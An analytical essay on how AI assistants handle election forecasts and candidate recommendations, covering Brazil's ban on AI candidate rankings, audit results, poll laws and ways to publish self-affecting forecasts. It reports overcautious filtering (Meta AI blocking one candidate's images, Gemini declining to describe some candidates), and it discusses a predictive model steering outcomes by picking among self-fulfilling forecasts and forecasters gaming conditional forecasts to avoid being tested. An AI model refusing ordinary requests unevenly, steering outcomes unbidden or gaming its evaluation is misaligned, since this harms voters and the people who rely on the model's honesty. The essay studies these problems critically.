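In December 2023 Google announced that its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, would answer only some types of election question (Hammer, 2023, *Google’s plan to quash AI-generated election misinformation*). The Princeton researchers Prem and Kshirsagar write that Gemini generally restricted its election answers during the 2024 American campaign and pointed people to material from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information.

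OpenAI (2024) reports that in the month before the US presidential election, ChatGPT referred people to CanIVote.org in about a million replies to questions such as where to vote. Starting on Election Day, it told people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters, and it gave this message in about 2 million replies over two days. OpenAI also tried to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates, even when users explicitly asked.

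Two years later, the assistants answered more of these questions themselves. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now gives registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, and live vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes both a banner that links to a voting guide and tests of whether Claude looks up current information. On more than 600 test questions about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time.

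Google also relaxed its restrictions. In June, Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered election questions, while the ordinary search page still left out AI content. The limits varied by country. In Brazil that September, the AI summaries above Google's search results did not refuse election questions, according to Estado de Minas' *Estudo inédito* (2026).

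The way developers measure political bias gives them a reason to let their models answer political questions. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count it against a model when it refuses to discuss certain political topics. Another Anthropic test used 600 prompts, half of them legitimate requests that Claude was supposed to fulfil. Prem and Kshirsagar suggest that firms also feel more comfortable answering because they believe they have found a workable way to be neutral.

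Prem and Kshirsagar found no election policy specific to Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot or Grok. Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok would readily endorse candidates.

### No published rule on predicting winners

Prem and Kshirsagar sort election requests into voting procedures, results, information about candidates and ballots, and producing campaign material. They have no category for forecasts, and neither do the policies they compare. The 2026 election statements from OpenAI and Anthropic cover accuracy, neutrality and misuse, but set no rule on predicting winners.

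The nearest provision is OpenAI's rule against discouraging voting. In 2024 it barred developers from using its models to build applications that discourage people from voting, for example by claiming that a vote is meaningless, and it still prohibits such uses. But the rule is aimed at people who misuse the product, and a voter who asks who will win and is told that one candidate has a 95% chance is not misusing it. The voting game run by Westwood and colleagues nevertheless suggests that such answers could keep some people from voting.

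Live vote counts raise a similar problem. OpenAI shows them "after polls close", but American polling stations close hours apart, so a count from the east coast can reach people in the west who can still vote. The French evidence on turnout suggests this matters most when early results seem to settle the election.

Anthropic addresses large-scale influence in a more general document, its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. The January 2026 version lists scale and correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. It explains that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It also warns that nudging people towards Claude's own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

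This is close to the concern about correlated answers, but it is about mistakes and opinions. A forecast can change the result even if it is accurate and free of opinion. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which ChatGPT should not manipulate users or hide relevant facts to nudge them in some direction. An honest forecast satisfies that principle too. Neither company's election statement gives self-fulfilling or self-defeating forecasts as a reason for any limit.

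### Whether assistants refuse to forecast

Without a published rule, people can only find out what assistants do by prompting them. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports a July 2026 test in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features all declined to forecast a winner, endorse candidates or advise on how to win an election. Evertune, which helps companies appear in AI answers, ran 63,000 prompts.

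That number is weak evidence about forecasts. Evertune lists four subjects for its prompts: the main national issues, the parties' positions on them, the main issues in Georgia's Senate race, and the two candidates' positions. None of these calls for a prediction, so it is unclear how often Evertune asked for one or how it worded the request.

In another test, around the end of May, Opper's *who will win the midterms 2026?* put that question to eight models. All stressed the uncertainty, but seven indicated that the Democrats, or the party out of power, had an advantage in at least part of Congress. Claude Opus 4.7 went further and called a Democratic House with a Republican Senate the most likely result, at perhaps 40% to 50%. Only Grok named no favourite, though it noted that the president's party often loses seats.

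Both results may be accurate. Companies add instructions to their own apps, and a model reached by another route may not receive them. Anthropic states that its instructions on Claude.ai cover political neutrality. The wording of the question also matters. In the nonprofit test that NPR reported in October, all the tools commonly cited betting markets when asked who was winning a race. Testers can also classify the same reply differently. A tester looking for a firm prediction would count "Democrats have an early advantage, but nobody can predict the winner" as a refusal, while one looking for a favourite would count it as a forecast.

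Several of Opper's answers were also badly out of date. The election was about five months away, but Grok put it more than two years away and Claude more than one. If a developer limits forecasts only in its own app, people may therefore get worse forecasts elsewhere.

A better test would ask each app and the model behind it the same questions, with and without web search. It would include "Who will win?", "Who is ahead?" and "What are the odds?", for small races as well as famous ones. Two people who don't know which assistant wrote each reply would sort the replies into refusals, reports of other people's forecasts, statements of a favourite, and probabilities. The testers should repeat each question many times, because even if none of 100 replies contains a forecast, the true rate could still be about 3%, and 300 of every 10,000 people who ask might get one.

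### Brazil's ban on recommending candidates

On 2 March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755*. Article 28, paragraph 1-C, forbids all companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns or parties, even if the user asks. They also may not express opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone directly or indirectly.

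Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, said the ban on recommendations was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how voters decide. The paragraph doesn't mention forecasts, but any forecast with more than one candidate orders them by their chances, so it could count as a ranking.

Because the courts had not yet settled what the rule covers, the research institute ITS Rio adopted that broad reading, which forbids rankings by any criterion, for its audit of seven assistants. It therefore called Perplexity's use of Polymarket odds an implicit ranking. It also noted that Brazil's National Monetary Council had banned trading in election contracts in April.

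On this reading, assistants face stricter limits than newspapers. A polling firm can register a poll with the court, as Paraná Pesquisas (2026) did for its July survey in Rio de Janeiro, and publish the candidates in order of support. The resolutions approved in March also require a formal declaration about the statistician responsible for each poll, according to Brasil 247's *TSE restringe propaganda eleitoral produzida por IA 72 horas antes da votação*. An assistant that repeated those figures in that order could be breaking the law.

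### What the ITS Rio audit found

ITS Rio asked the assistants questions such as "Who should I vote for?" and "Who is the best candidate for governor?", starting a new conversation for each question. The table shows the share of answers that contained a ranking. The July figures come from Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026).

| Assistant | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
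| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

Rankings became more common after the court banned them, but the rise from March to May came entirely from Meta AI. In March, the assistant blocked election questions. Meta replaced its underlying model in April, and by May every answer from Meta AI contained a ranking. Among the other six assistants, the average share of answers with a ranking fell from 77% to 74%.

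The sample was also small. In May each assistant received 12 questions, 11 about candidates and one about voting machines, so a single answer about candidates changed its score by 9 percentage points. ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% could be due to one answer. The date of the first round is also uncertain. ITS Rio dates it to March, before the rule took effect, while Exame's *Eleições* (2026) reports that it ran between March and April.

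The July round asked about governors in all 26 states and the Federal District, up from five states. Alves (2026) reports in *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* that 93% of answers about governors contained rankings, compared with 81% of answers about the presidency. With the same mix of questions as in May, the July average would have been about 86%, so the new mix accounts for about a third of the increase since May. Most of the rest came from Claude and DeepSeek.

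Under the audit's broad definition, rankings include numbered lists and answers that name a favourite, give one candidate more prominence, or mention only a few candidates without explaining why. On 3 July Claude told the researchers that voting was a personal decision and that it would not tell them whom to choose. It then offered an overview of the main candidates, starting with President Lula, and the researchers counted this as a ranking.

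Other answers would break the rule on any reading. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports that the news agency AFP asked chatbots for the best candidates a few weeks after the ban, and ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options. De Freitas had already ruled out running. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that a study by the campaign group Eko also found chatbots suggesting candidates in August. A rate that counts these answers together with Claude's overview can't show how many voters received an actual recommendation.

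Some answers did not rank candidates. DeepSeek named nobody when asked for the best candidate for governor of Pernambuco, and suggested comparing proposals, records in office and alliances. In July, ChatGPT answered "Who should I vote for?" in the presidential race with criteria for choosing. It had ranked candidates every previous time in the audit. Such answers comply with the rule, but a voter who has never heard of the candidates still has to find out who they are.

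An assistant that names several candidates has to put one first. A study by the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian research institution, found in October that assistants avoided recommending a vote but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, adds that this order isn't a sign of political preference. But if being named first helps a candidate at all, these answers nudge nearly every reader toward the same one.

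Assistants can also name the same candidates while citing different sources. In the September study that Estado de Minas reported, VeroRank ran 1,269 queries through ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries. ChatGPT and Gemini shared fewer than 8 in 100 of the sources they cited. The three systems agreed about 2.4 times as much on which candidates to mention as on which sources to cite. VeroRank sells this kind of monitoring and used the study to launch its product.

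### How Brazil enforced its rule

The resolution sets no specific penalty for an assistant that recommends a candidate. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine but companies could challenge the amount. Monitoring is also difficult because an assistant's behaviour changes with the context, the day, the user and each update, as Karina Santos, who helped run the ITS Rio audit, points out in *Estudo mostra que 85% dos chatbots de IA ranqueiam ou priorizam pré-candidatos* (2026).

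The court relied partly on compliance plans written by the companies. By September, OpenAI, Google, Meta, X and several others had submitted theirs, and the court was still reviewing them, according to Jornal do Commercio's *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026* (2026). In its plan, OpenAI listed safeguards against voting recommendations but warned that they could not remove every risk or guarantee correct answers. The newspaper's list did not include Anthropic, DeepSeek or Perplexity, although ITS Rio had found rankings in their assistants' answers.

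Federal prosecutors met representatives of the seven assistants that ITS Rio had tested, as Veja's *MPF e TSE apertam o cerco contra desinformação por inteligência artificial* reports. The electoral prosecutor's office then opened an inquiry into whether AI companies were breaking the rules, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*.

The court's best-documented order to an AI company came after an assistant refused too many requests. Shortly before the presidential run-off in October, Lula's campaign complained that Meta's AI would generate images of Flávio Bolsonaro but not of Lula. Meta replied that it had temporarily blocked candidate recommendations and images to comply with the election rules.

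On 15 October a judge ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally and not to restrict the reach of posts about them, or be fined 500,000 reais for each day it disobeyed, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *TSE determina isonomia após IA da Meta barrar imagens de Lula* (2026). The judge found that Meta's filter had failed, but saw no evidence that the failure was deliberate or repeated. By the next day four of the court's seven judges had voted to uphold the order, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *TSE tem maioria para ordenar que Meta garanta isonomia a candidatos* (2026).

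Gemini had made a similar mistake in São Paulo's 2024 mayoral election. Folha de S.Paulo found that it declined to say who Guilherme Boulos and Tabata Amaral were but described four of their opponents in detail, according to *Nova regra do TSE proíbe ChatGPT de privilegiar candidatos* (2026). A filter that catches some candidates' names and misses others can favour a candidate even if it is meant to be neutral.

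### Laws on publishing polls before a vote

Governments limited election forecasts long before chatbots existed, mainly by restricting when people may publish polls. Italy's Law 28 of 2000 bans publication in the last 15 days before a vote, and Spain's electoral law bans it in the last five. France forbids new polls on the day before the vote and election day.

Other countries allow polls almost until voting ends. In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court struck down a three-day ban because it restricted free expression more than the government could justify, and the law now bans only new polls on election day. Brazil's Supreme Court rejected a 15-day ban in 2006. British law permits ordinary polls throughout the campaign but forbids publishing exit polls, or forecasts based on them, until voting ends.

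The evidence on turnout supports the short bans better than the long ones, because the clearest effects came from results or exit polls that people saw while they could still vote. A two-week ban also withholds information that tactical voters need, while parties and donors can still get it by paying for private polls.

These laws fit assistants poorly. French law defines a poll as a survey of a sample of people, so it doesn't cover an assistant's own estimate. An assistant that searches the web can also find a forecast on a foreign site, as French voters could read Belgian and Swiss exit polls in 2017. A regulator can see when a newspaper breaks a ban, but to catch an assistant it would have to ask the right question at the right time.

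From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it ends, Brazil's resolution bans publishing new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or other public figure. The ban would not normally cover a chatbot's forecast of the winner.

### Financial answers and the rules on personal advice

Financial law distinguishes mainly between personal and general advice. The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 exempts genuine publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave all subscribers the same impersonal advice. European Union rules likewise define investment advice as a personal recommendation, so they exclude recommendations issued only to the public.

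These rules protect customers from unsuitable advice, such as a recommendation to buy a risky share when they will soon need the money. They don't address the effects of herding, in which many people follow the same tip, that regulators warn about.

An AI assistant can tailor financial advice to the user's age and savings, as a licensed adviser would, but it can also favour the same few companies for everyone, as a newsletter does. A firm that made its assistant's advice less personal to avoid the licensing rules might make its users' purchases more alike.

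Developers' policies follow the same distinction. The usage policies OpenAI introduced in October 2025 barred people from using its products to give tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Anthropic's policy of the same year classed investment advice as a high-risk use. Businesses that offered it to consumers through Claude had to disclose that they used AI and have a qualified professional review the output. Neither provision mentions price forecasts.

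These policies still allowed many investment answers, so an assistant may decline to choose between two mayoral candidates but name ten shares to buy. Researchers have obtained full portfolios from GPT models and daily stock picks from several chatbots. The companies also sell to the finance industry. In July 2025, Anthropic launched a version of Claude that financial firms can connect to market data providers.

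Market-manipulation laws don't close this gap because they mainly target deception, such as spreading a false rumour to sell shares at a profit. An assistant that gives everyone an honest forecast isn't deceiving anyone, even if its users' trades push the price to the predicted level.

### What refusal prevents and what it costs

Refusing to answer is the simplest way to keep an assistant from changing an outcome. It works even if the developer doesn't know how readers will react or how many will ask. An assistant that recommends no party can't favour one in the way the Dutch and German tests found. A refusal is also easier to check than an answer, because an auditor can see whether the assistant named a candidate without deciding which candidate the user should have preferred.

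The benefit of refusing depends on what people do next. Suppose 100,000 voters ask who will win, and the assistant gives the leader an 84% chance. If they react like the players in the voting game, about 5,800 of them stay at home. If the assistant refuses and 60,000 of them turn to a website that gives the leader a 95% chance, about 4,600 stay at home, so refusing prevents only about a fifth of the loss. If more than about three-quarters of the 100,000 went to that website, refusing would lose more votes than answering.

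The result also depends on who visits the website. If the assistant's users are evenly divided, each side loses about 2,900 votes and the lead stays the same. But if the people who look elsewhere all support the leader, the leader loses 4,600 votes and the opponent loses none. No study has measured where people go after an assistant refuses to make an election forecast, so nobody can tell how realistic this is. Grok will endorse candidates, though, which shows that some people could easily find an alternative.

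Refusing to answer also withholds help that some voters need. Tactical voters need to know which candidate to unite behind. In local races, an assistant may be the only convenient source, so a refusal can leave people with little besides a party leaflet or the names on the ballot.

A sudden refusal to discuss one bank can also look like bad news to its depositors. Announcing a fixed rule for all banks in advance avoids this, but the rule also blocks harmless questions. Similarly, an assistant that refuses to discuss any candidate treats candidates more equally than one that decides name by name, although its refusal hurts newcomers more than well-known candidates.

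## Ways to publish an answer that many people will act on

A developer can use several methods to keep readers' reactions from making its answer wrong or causing harm. The right method depends on how much the developer knows about its readers and whether they need to make the same choice or different ones.

### Publishing a forecast that comes true

A forecaster who knows how people will react to each possible forecast can publish a fixed point, which is a forecast that stays accurate after people act on it. If half the region will act on the festival forecast, the organiser publishes 500 instead of 400, and 500 people come. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as a standard of honesty, because readers can't plan around a published chance if the actual chance may be far above or below it. Publishing a fixed point is most practical for events that recur with much the same audience,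 such as Friday traffic.

The newspaper's forecast about the bank has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster minimizing the penalty would therefore avoid 60%, but would have no reason to prefer the forecast that leads to the bank probably surviving over the one that leads to it probably failing. An asymmetric scoring rule, such as the ones Oesterheld and colleagues constructed to limit errors, would break the tie. Whoever designed the rule would then have decided, perhaps without noticing, whether the bank would probably survive.

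Leaving the choice to the AI has its own dangers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a model which selects among fixed points is steering the world toward an outcome nobody asked for. It may select very stable futures because they are easy to predict. People might refuse to carry out a plan that the model predicts will end badly, but this only pushes the model toward predictable futures that seem good to them. People may also bring about an obviously bad future if each of them gains by acting on the prediction, as depositors do in a bank run.

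A regulator with a duty to protect depositors could reasonably choose 10% and explain why. An AI company has no such duty, and it might have its own deposits at the bank. In the three-candidate election, telling voters that B can beat A could make it true, and so could telling them that C can beat A. It is hard to think of anyone who should be allowed to choose which one voters are told.

One rule is to publish the fixed point closest to what would happen if nobody read a forecast. For the bank, that fixed point is 10%, if depositors who see no forecast behave as they would after reading 10%. In the election, A would win if nobody read a forecast, so this apparently neutral rule would help a candidate whom 60% of voters like least.

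Economists face a similar choice when they model forecasters. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a forecast that influences a decision-maker, whose action then changes the outcome. Two equilibrium forecasts can exist, and the paper adopts the less biased one. That is reasonable for explaining how forecasters behave, but it doesn't show which future a public forecaster should bring about.

Publishing 10% is still forecasting, since the figure is accurate. But 90% would also be accurate if published, so the publisher has to defend choosing 10% as a decision about the bank.

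### Forecasting the outcome of each response

A conditional forecast gives the predicted outcome for each action readers might take and leaves the choice to them. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures under several levels of pollution, an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025).

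In their main example, about Covid-19, officials impose social distancing, which always keeps cases low, if the published chance of many cases is above 50%. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so every unconditional forecast is wrong. But the forecast "many cases if no distancing, few if distancing" is correct. Officials read it and impose distancing, and there are few cases.

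Boeken and colleagues call a target forecast-invariant if the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once we know which action people took. In symbols,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where Y is the outcome, A is the action, and do(F) means that someone publishes the forecast F. They proved that, if we know only what influences what, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through A and no hidden cause influences both A and Y.

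Either condition can easily fail. Suppose the forecast is 10,000 cases without distancing rules and 2,000 with them. Many readers are frightened by the first figure and stay at home, officials see the empty streets and impose no rules, and 6,000 people fall ill. Or suppose officials also act on private reports that hospitals are filling up. They are then more likely to impose rules when the outbreak is bad, so more than 2,000 people may fall ill despite the rules.

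The forecaster can fix the first failure by stating a condition, such as "10,000 cases if there are no rules and people go out as usual". But three yes-or-no conditions require eight forecasts, and few readers will study them all.

In a forecast for a mass audience, the most useful condition is often how many people act. In the road example, A takes 27 minutes with 3,000 cars, 35 with 5,000 and 43 with 7,000. These times hold however drivers react to the forecast. But a driver choosing a road still has to guess how many others will choose A. A conditional forecast is therefore more useful to someone who controls the response, such as a health minister, than to one person in a crowd.

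### Forecasts that nobody will test

Conditional forecasts also create a new way to cheat. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there and send everyone to Route B, which is easier to predict. The forecast for B proves accurate, and nobody discovers that the one for A was false.

Suppose a firm is choosing between two advertisements, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance (the figures are from Boeken and colleagues). The firm will run whichever the forecaster rates higher. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster rates the better advertisement at 20%, the firm runs the worse one and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

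One solution is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the firm's decision turns out, with a bonus for accuracy that is too small for the forecaster to gain by causing a worse decision. Another is for the firm to choose at random occasionally, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. If the firm runs an advertisement only 5% of the time, it multiplies that advertisement's score by 20 to compensate. Both solutions are difficult for a public assistant, because the developer would have to know what millions of users want or get some of them to act at random.

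If people take every action at least occasionally, conditional forecasts could also end the cycle of retraining a model because its own forecasts changed the outcomes. Boeken and colleagues proved that, for a forecast-invariant target, one round of retraining under ideal conditions produces a correct model that further retraining won't change. The hospital software whose warnings kept appearing and disappearing would forecast a 40% chance of return without extra care and 15% with it, and both figures would stay correct whichever patients received the care. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

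### Giving different users different advice

An assistant can avoid crowding a quiet road by recommending it to only some of its users. In the road example, 3,000 drivers started on A and 7,000 on B. If the assistant recommends A to two in seven of B's drivers, chosen at random, and they all switch, both roads take 35 minutes.

To do this, the assistant needs the number of cars on each road and the share of drivers who will follow its advice. If only 40% follow it, the assistant has to advise 5,000 drivers to move 2,000. It also needs data on what rival assistants are advising. If two assistants each move 2,000 drivers, road A carries 7,000 cars and takes 43 minutes.

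A single public forecast can sometimes have the same effect. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) proves that a forecast of total use can be self-fulfilling and lead people to an arrangement in which nobody would gain by changing plans. But it notes that coordination is difficult when all the users are alike, because they respond to the same forecast in the same way. One forecast may therefore be enough to spread out drivers if they differ in how much they hate queues, but identical drivers need different advice.

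When both roads take 35 minutes, the assistant can tell one driver to take A and another to take B without deceiving either. But drivers as a group were better off before the advice. To minimize the average journey time, the assistant would have to move 500 of A's original 3,000 drivers to B, which would save the other 2,500 two minutes each but add eight minutes to the journey of each driver it moved.

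The assistant could make this fairer by having drivers take turns on B. If each of the 3,000 drivers takes B one morning in six, they all average 26 minutes 40 seconds instead of 27 minutes. But on a driver's turn, B takes ten minutes longer than A, so the assistant would be lying if it told that driver B was the better road. An honest assistant would say, "B will take ten minutes longer today, but it's your turn, and this keeps A moving." Some drivers would refuse, and some would have a good reason, such as a nurse who is late for a shift. The company might also be tempted to excuse its paying subscribers from their turns.

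Varied advice would do harm in the three-candidate election, where A's opponents can win only by uniting.

### Withholding answers at random to measure their effect

A developer can measure how much publishing an answer changes the outcome by withholding the answer in randomly chosen places or periods. This is a practical variant of erasure, which withholds answers to train the model.

Suppose many regions hold similar festivals, and people expect 300 visitors at each. An average of 400 people come where the assistant gives no forecast, and 450 come where it forecasts 400. That forecast is 100 above expectations and adds 50 visitors, so the reaction slope is 0.5. The developer can then calculate that a forecast of 500 would come true.

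As with erasure, the developer has to withhold the answer from whole towns or for whole days, not just from scattered individuals. Google Maps used alternate days in its experiment on congested roads. Something like a share price is the same everywhere, so the developer can only compare periods, but the effects of Monday's answer may last into Tuesday. For a one-off event such as a national election or the failure of a particular bank, there is nothing to compare.

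People in towns without the forecast may also hear it from a relative or get it from another company's assistant, which makes the effect look smaller than it is and requires a larger trial. The table assumes a standard deviation of 5 points in turnout between similar towns and an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Effect of the answer on turnout | Share of the effect that leaks into towns without the answer | Towns needed in each group |
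|---|---|---|
| 2 points | None | About 100 |
| 2 points | 25% | About 175 |
| 2 points | 50% | About 390 |
| 1 point | None | About 390 |
| 1 point | 50% | About 1,570 |

The number of towns in the trial matters far more than the number of users, so a developer would learn little from a million users in ten towns. An assistant used worldwide reaches enough towns, but the trial would have to cover many local elections or festivals of the same kind.

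Consent is harder to obtain than in a medical trial. Users might agree to occasional gaps in the service, but the trial could also affect the traffic or election results of neighbours who haven't agreed to it. It could change the outcome of a close local election. The developer could reduce that risk by pairing towns with similar voting records and withholding the forecast from one town in each pair. It should never withhold a flood warning, and it should announce the trial in advance so that a missing answer doesn't alarm anyone.

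### Ranges, delays and notes

A forecaster who doesn't know exactly how readers will react can publish a range. If the festival's slope is between 0 and 0.5, a range of 400 to 500 will be correct whichever figure in it readers treat as the forecast. A range of 380 to 420, centered on the 400 people who would come if nobody read the forecast, would be wrong with a slope of 0.5, because at least 440 people would come. The range therefore has to allow for readers' reaction as well as ordinary uncertainty. For a bank where forecasts of 10% and 90% would both prove correct, such a range would be too wide to be useful.

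Readers may also ignore the range. The Bank of England used to publish fan charts, which surround a central forecast with shaded bands of probability. In his 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke wrote that the charts "receive little attention from the public" and should be dropped (quoted in MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*). But the German experiment with margins of error suggests that some readers do notice uncertainty.

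Timing can also limit the reaction. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 study in Germany and Poland that forecast only a short time ahead, so that new health measures would have little effect on the numbers. This works for outcomes that change slowly, but not in a stock market, where people act within seconds. A developer could instead delay the answer until nobody can act on it, as British law requires for exit polls, but then it can't help anyone decide.

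A note such as "many people are reading this forecast" is easy to add, but it could help or do harm. It might persuade some drivers to avoid the recommended road. In a bank run, it might make things worse by letting each depositor know that others had seen the same warning, much as the notices in the Rome experiment helped players to coordinate. Disclaimers may have little effect, judging by the February 2026 essay whose authors had said it was not a prediction. Nobody seems to have tested a note about wide readership on an assistant's answers, although a developer could easily show it to users in some towns and not others.

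### What central banks have learned

Central banks have decades of experience publishing forecasts they know will change behaviour, though they used to be less open. Mena (2026) recalls in *Is it a problem if the Fed speaks too much?* that the Federal Reserve issued no statement after its meetings until 1994, so traders had to infer its interest-rate decisions from market movements. Four times a year since 2012, it has also published the "dot plot", a chart of where each policymaker thinks interest rates should go, without names.

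The Fed often wants these forecasts to influence people. In 2022 its officials used projections and speeches to signal that they were serious about raising rates. Derek Tang, an economist at Monetary Policy Analytics, told Mena that this helped fight inflation, so the Fed didn't have to raise rates even higher.

A central bank has a better claim than an AI company to choose among possible futures. Congress has told the Fed to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, and the Fed can change interest rates if events depart from its forecast. An AI company whose assistant forecasts 2% inflation has no such mandate and no way to bring inflation back to 2% if it drifts.

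Central banks have also struggled with conditional forecasts. Bernanke (2024) explains in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that the Bank's central forecast assumed interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, even when its own rate-setters expected something else. Traders who used the forecast to guess future rates could therefore misread it. The rate-setters could have used their judgement to adjust the forecast and offset the assumption, but Bernanke warned that this would send markets inaccurate signals about the rates the rate-setters thought necessary.

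Bernanke recommended giving the central forecast less prominence and publishing alternative scenarios, which could include the likely results of different interest-rate decisions. The Bank of England adopted the approach in 2025, and former rate-setters still supported it a year later, according to Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*. Their support is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the public understands scenarios better than fan charts.

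The Fed has moved towards saying less. In June 2026 its new chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to contribute to the dot plot, the chart of policymakers' interest-rate projections, though the other 18 policymakers did. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reports that Warsh has long criticised forward guidance, or advance signals about interest rates, for locking policymakers into a path when the data may change. Other policymakers say openness makes the Fed's decisions more effective.

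Warsh gave another reason in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026). Market prices are perhaps a central bank's most important source of information, but the bank learns nothing new from them if markets are only "reflecting back what we've said". Morris, Shin and Tong raised the same concern earlier about a central bank that shapes beliefs too successfully. It applies equally to a developer that retrains its model on outcomes the model influenced.

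The same press conference offers some evidence about caveats. Nine policymakers' dots pointed to a rate rise by the end of the year, and a reporter said markets had taken this as guidance. Warsh replied that colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil, "with the big erasers", and didn't feel bound by them. Investors were already pricing in a strong chance of a rise by September.

The Federal Reserve (2026) still published projections in September, and a task force on its communications was due to finish by the end of the year. The Fed had raised rates by a quarter of a point by late October, and it left them unchanged at its meeting that month. Warsh gave little indication of what would justify another rise. Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* quotes Ali Hassan of Thornburg Investment Management, who thought refusing to give guidance "risks being self-defeating".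 Warsh was counting on high market interest rates to restrain spending, but short-term rates fell as investors bought bonds. This is one investor's reading of one meeting, but traders had to draw inferences from what Warsh left out, as they did before 1994.
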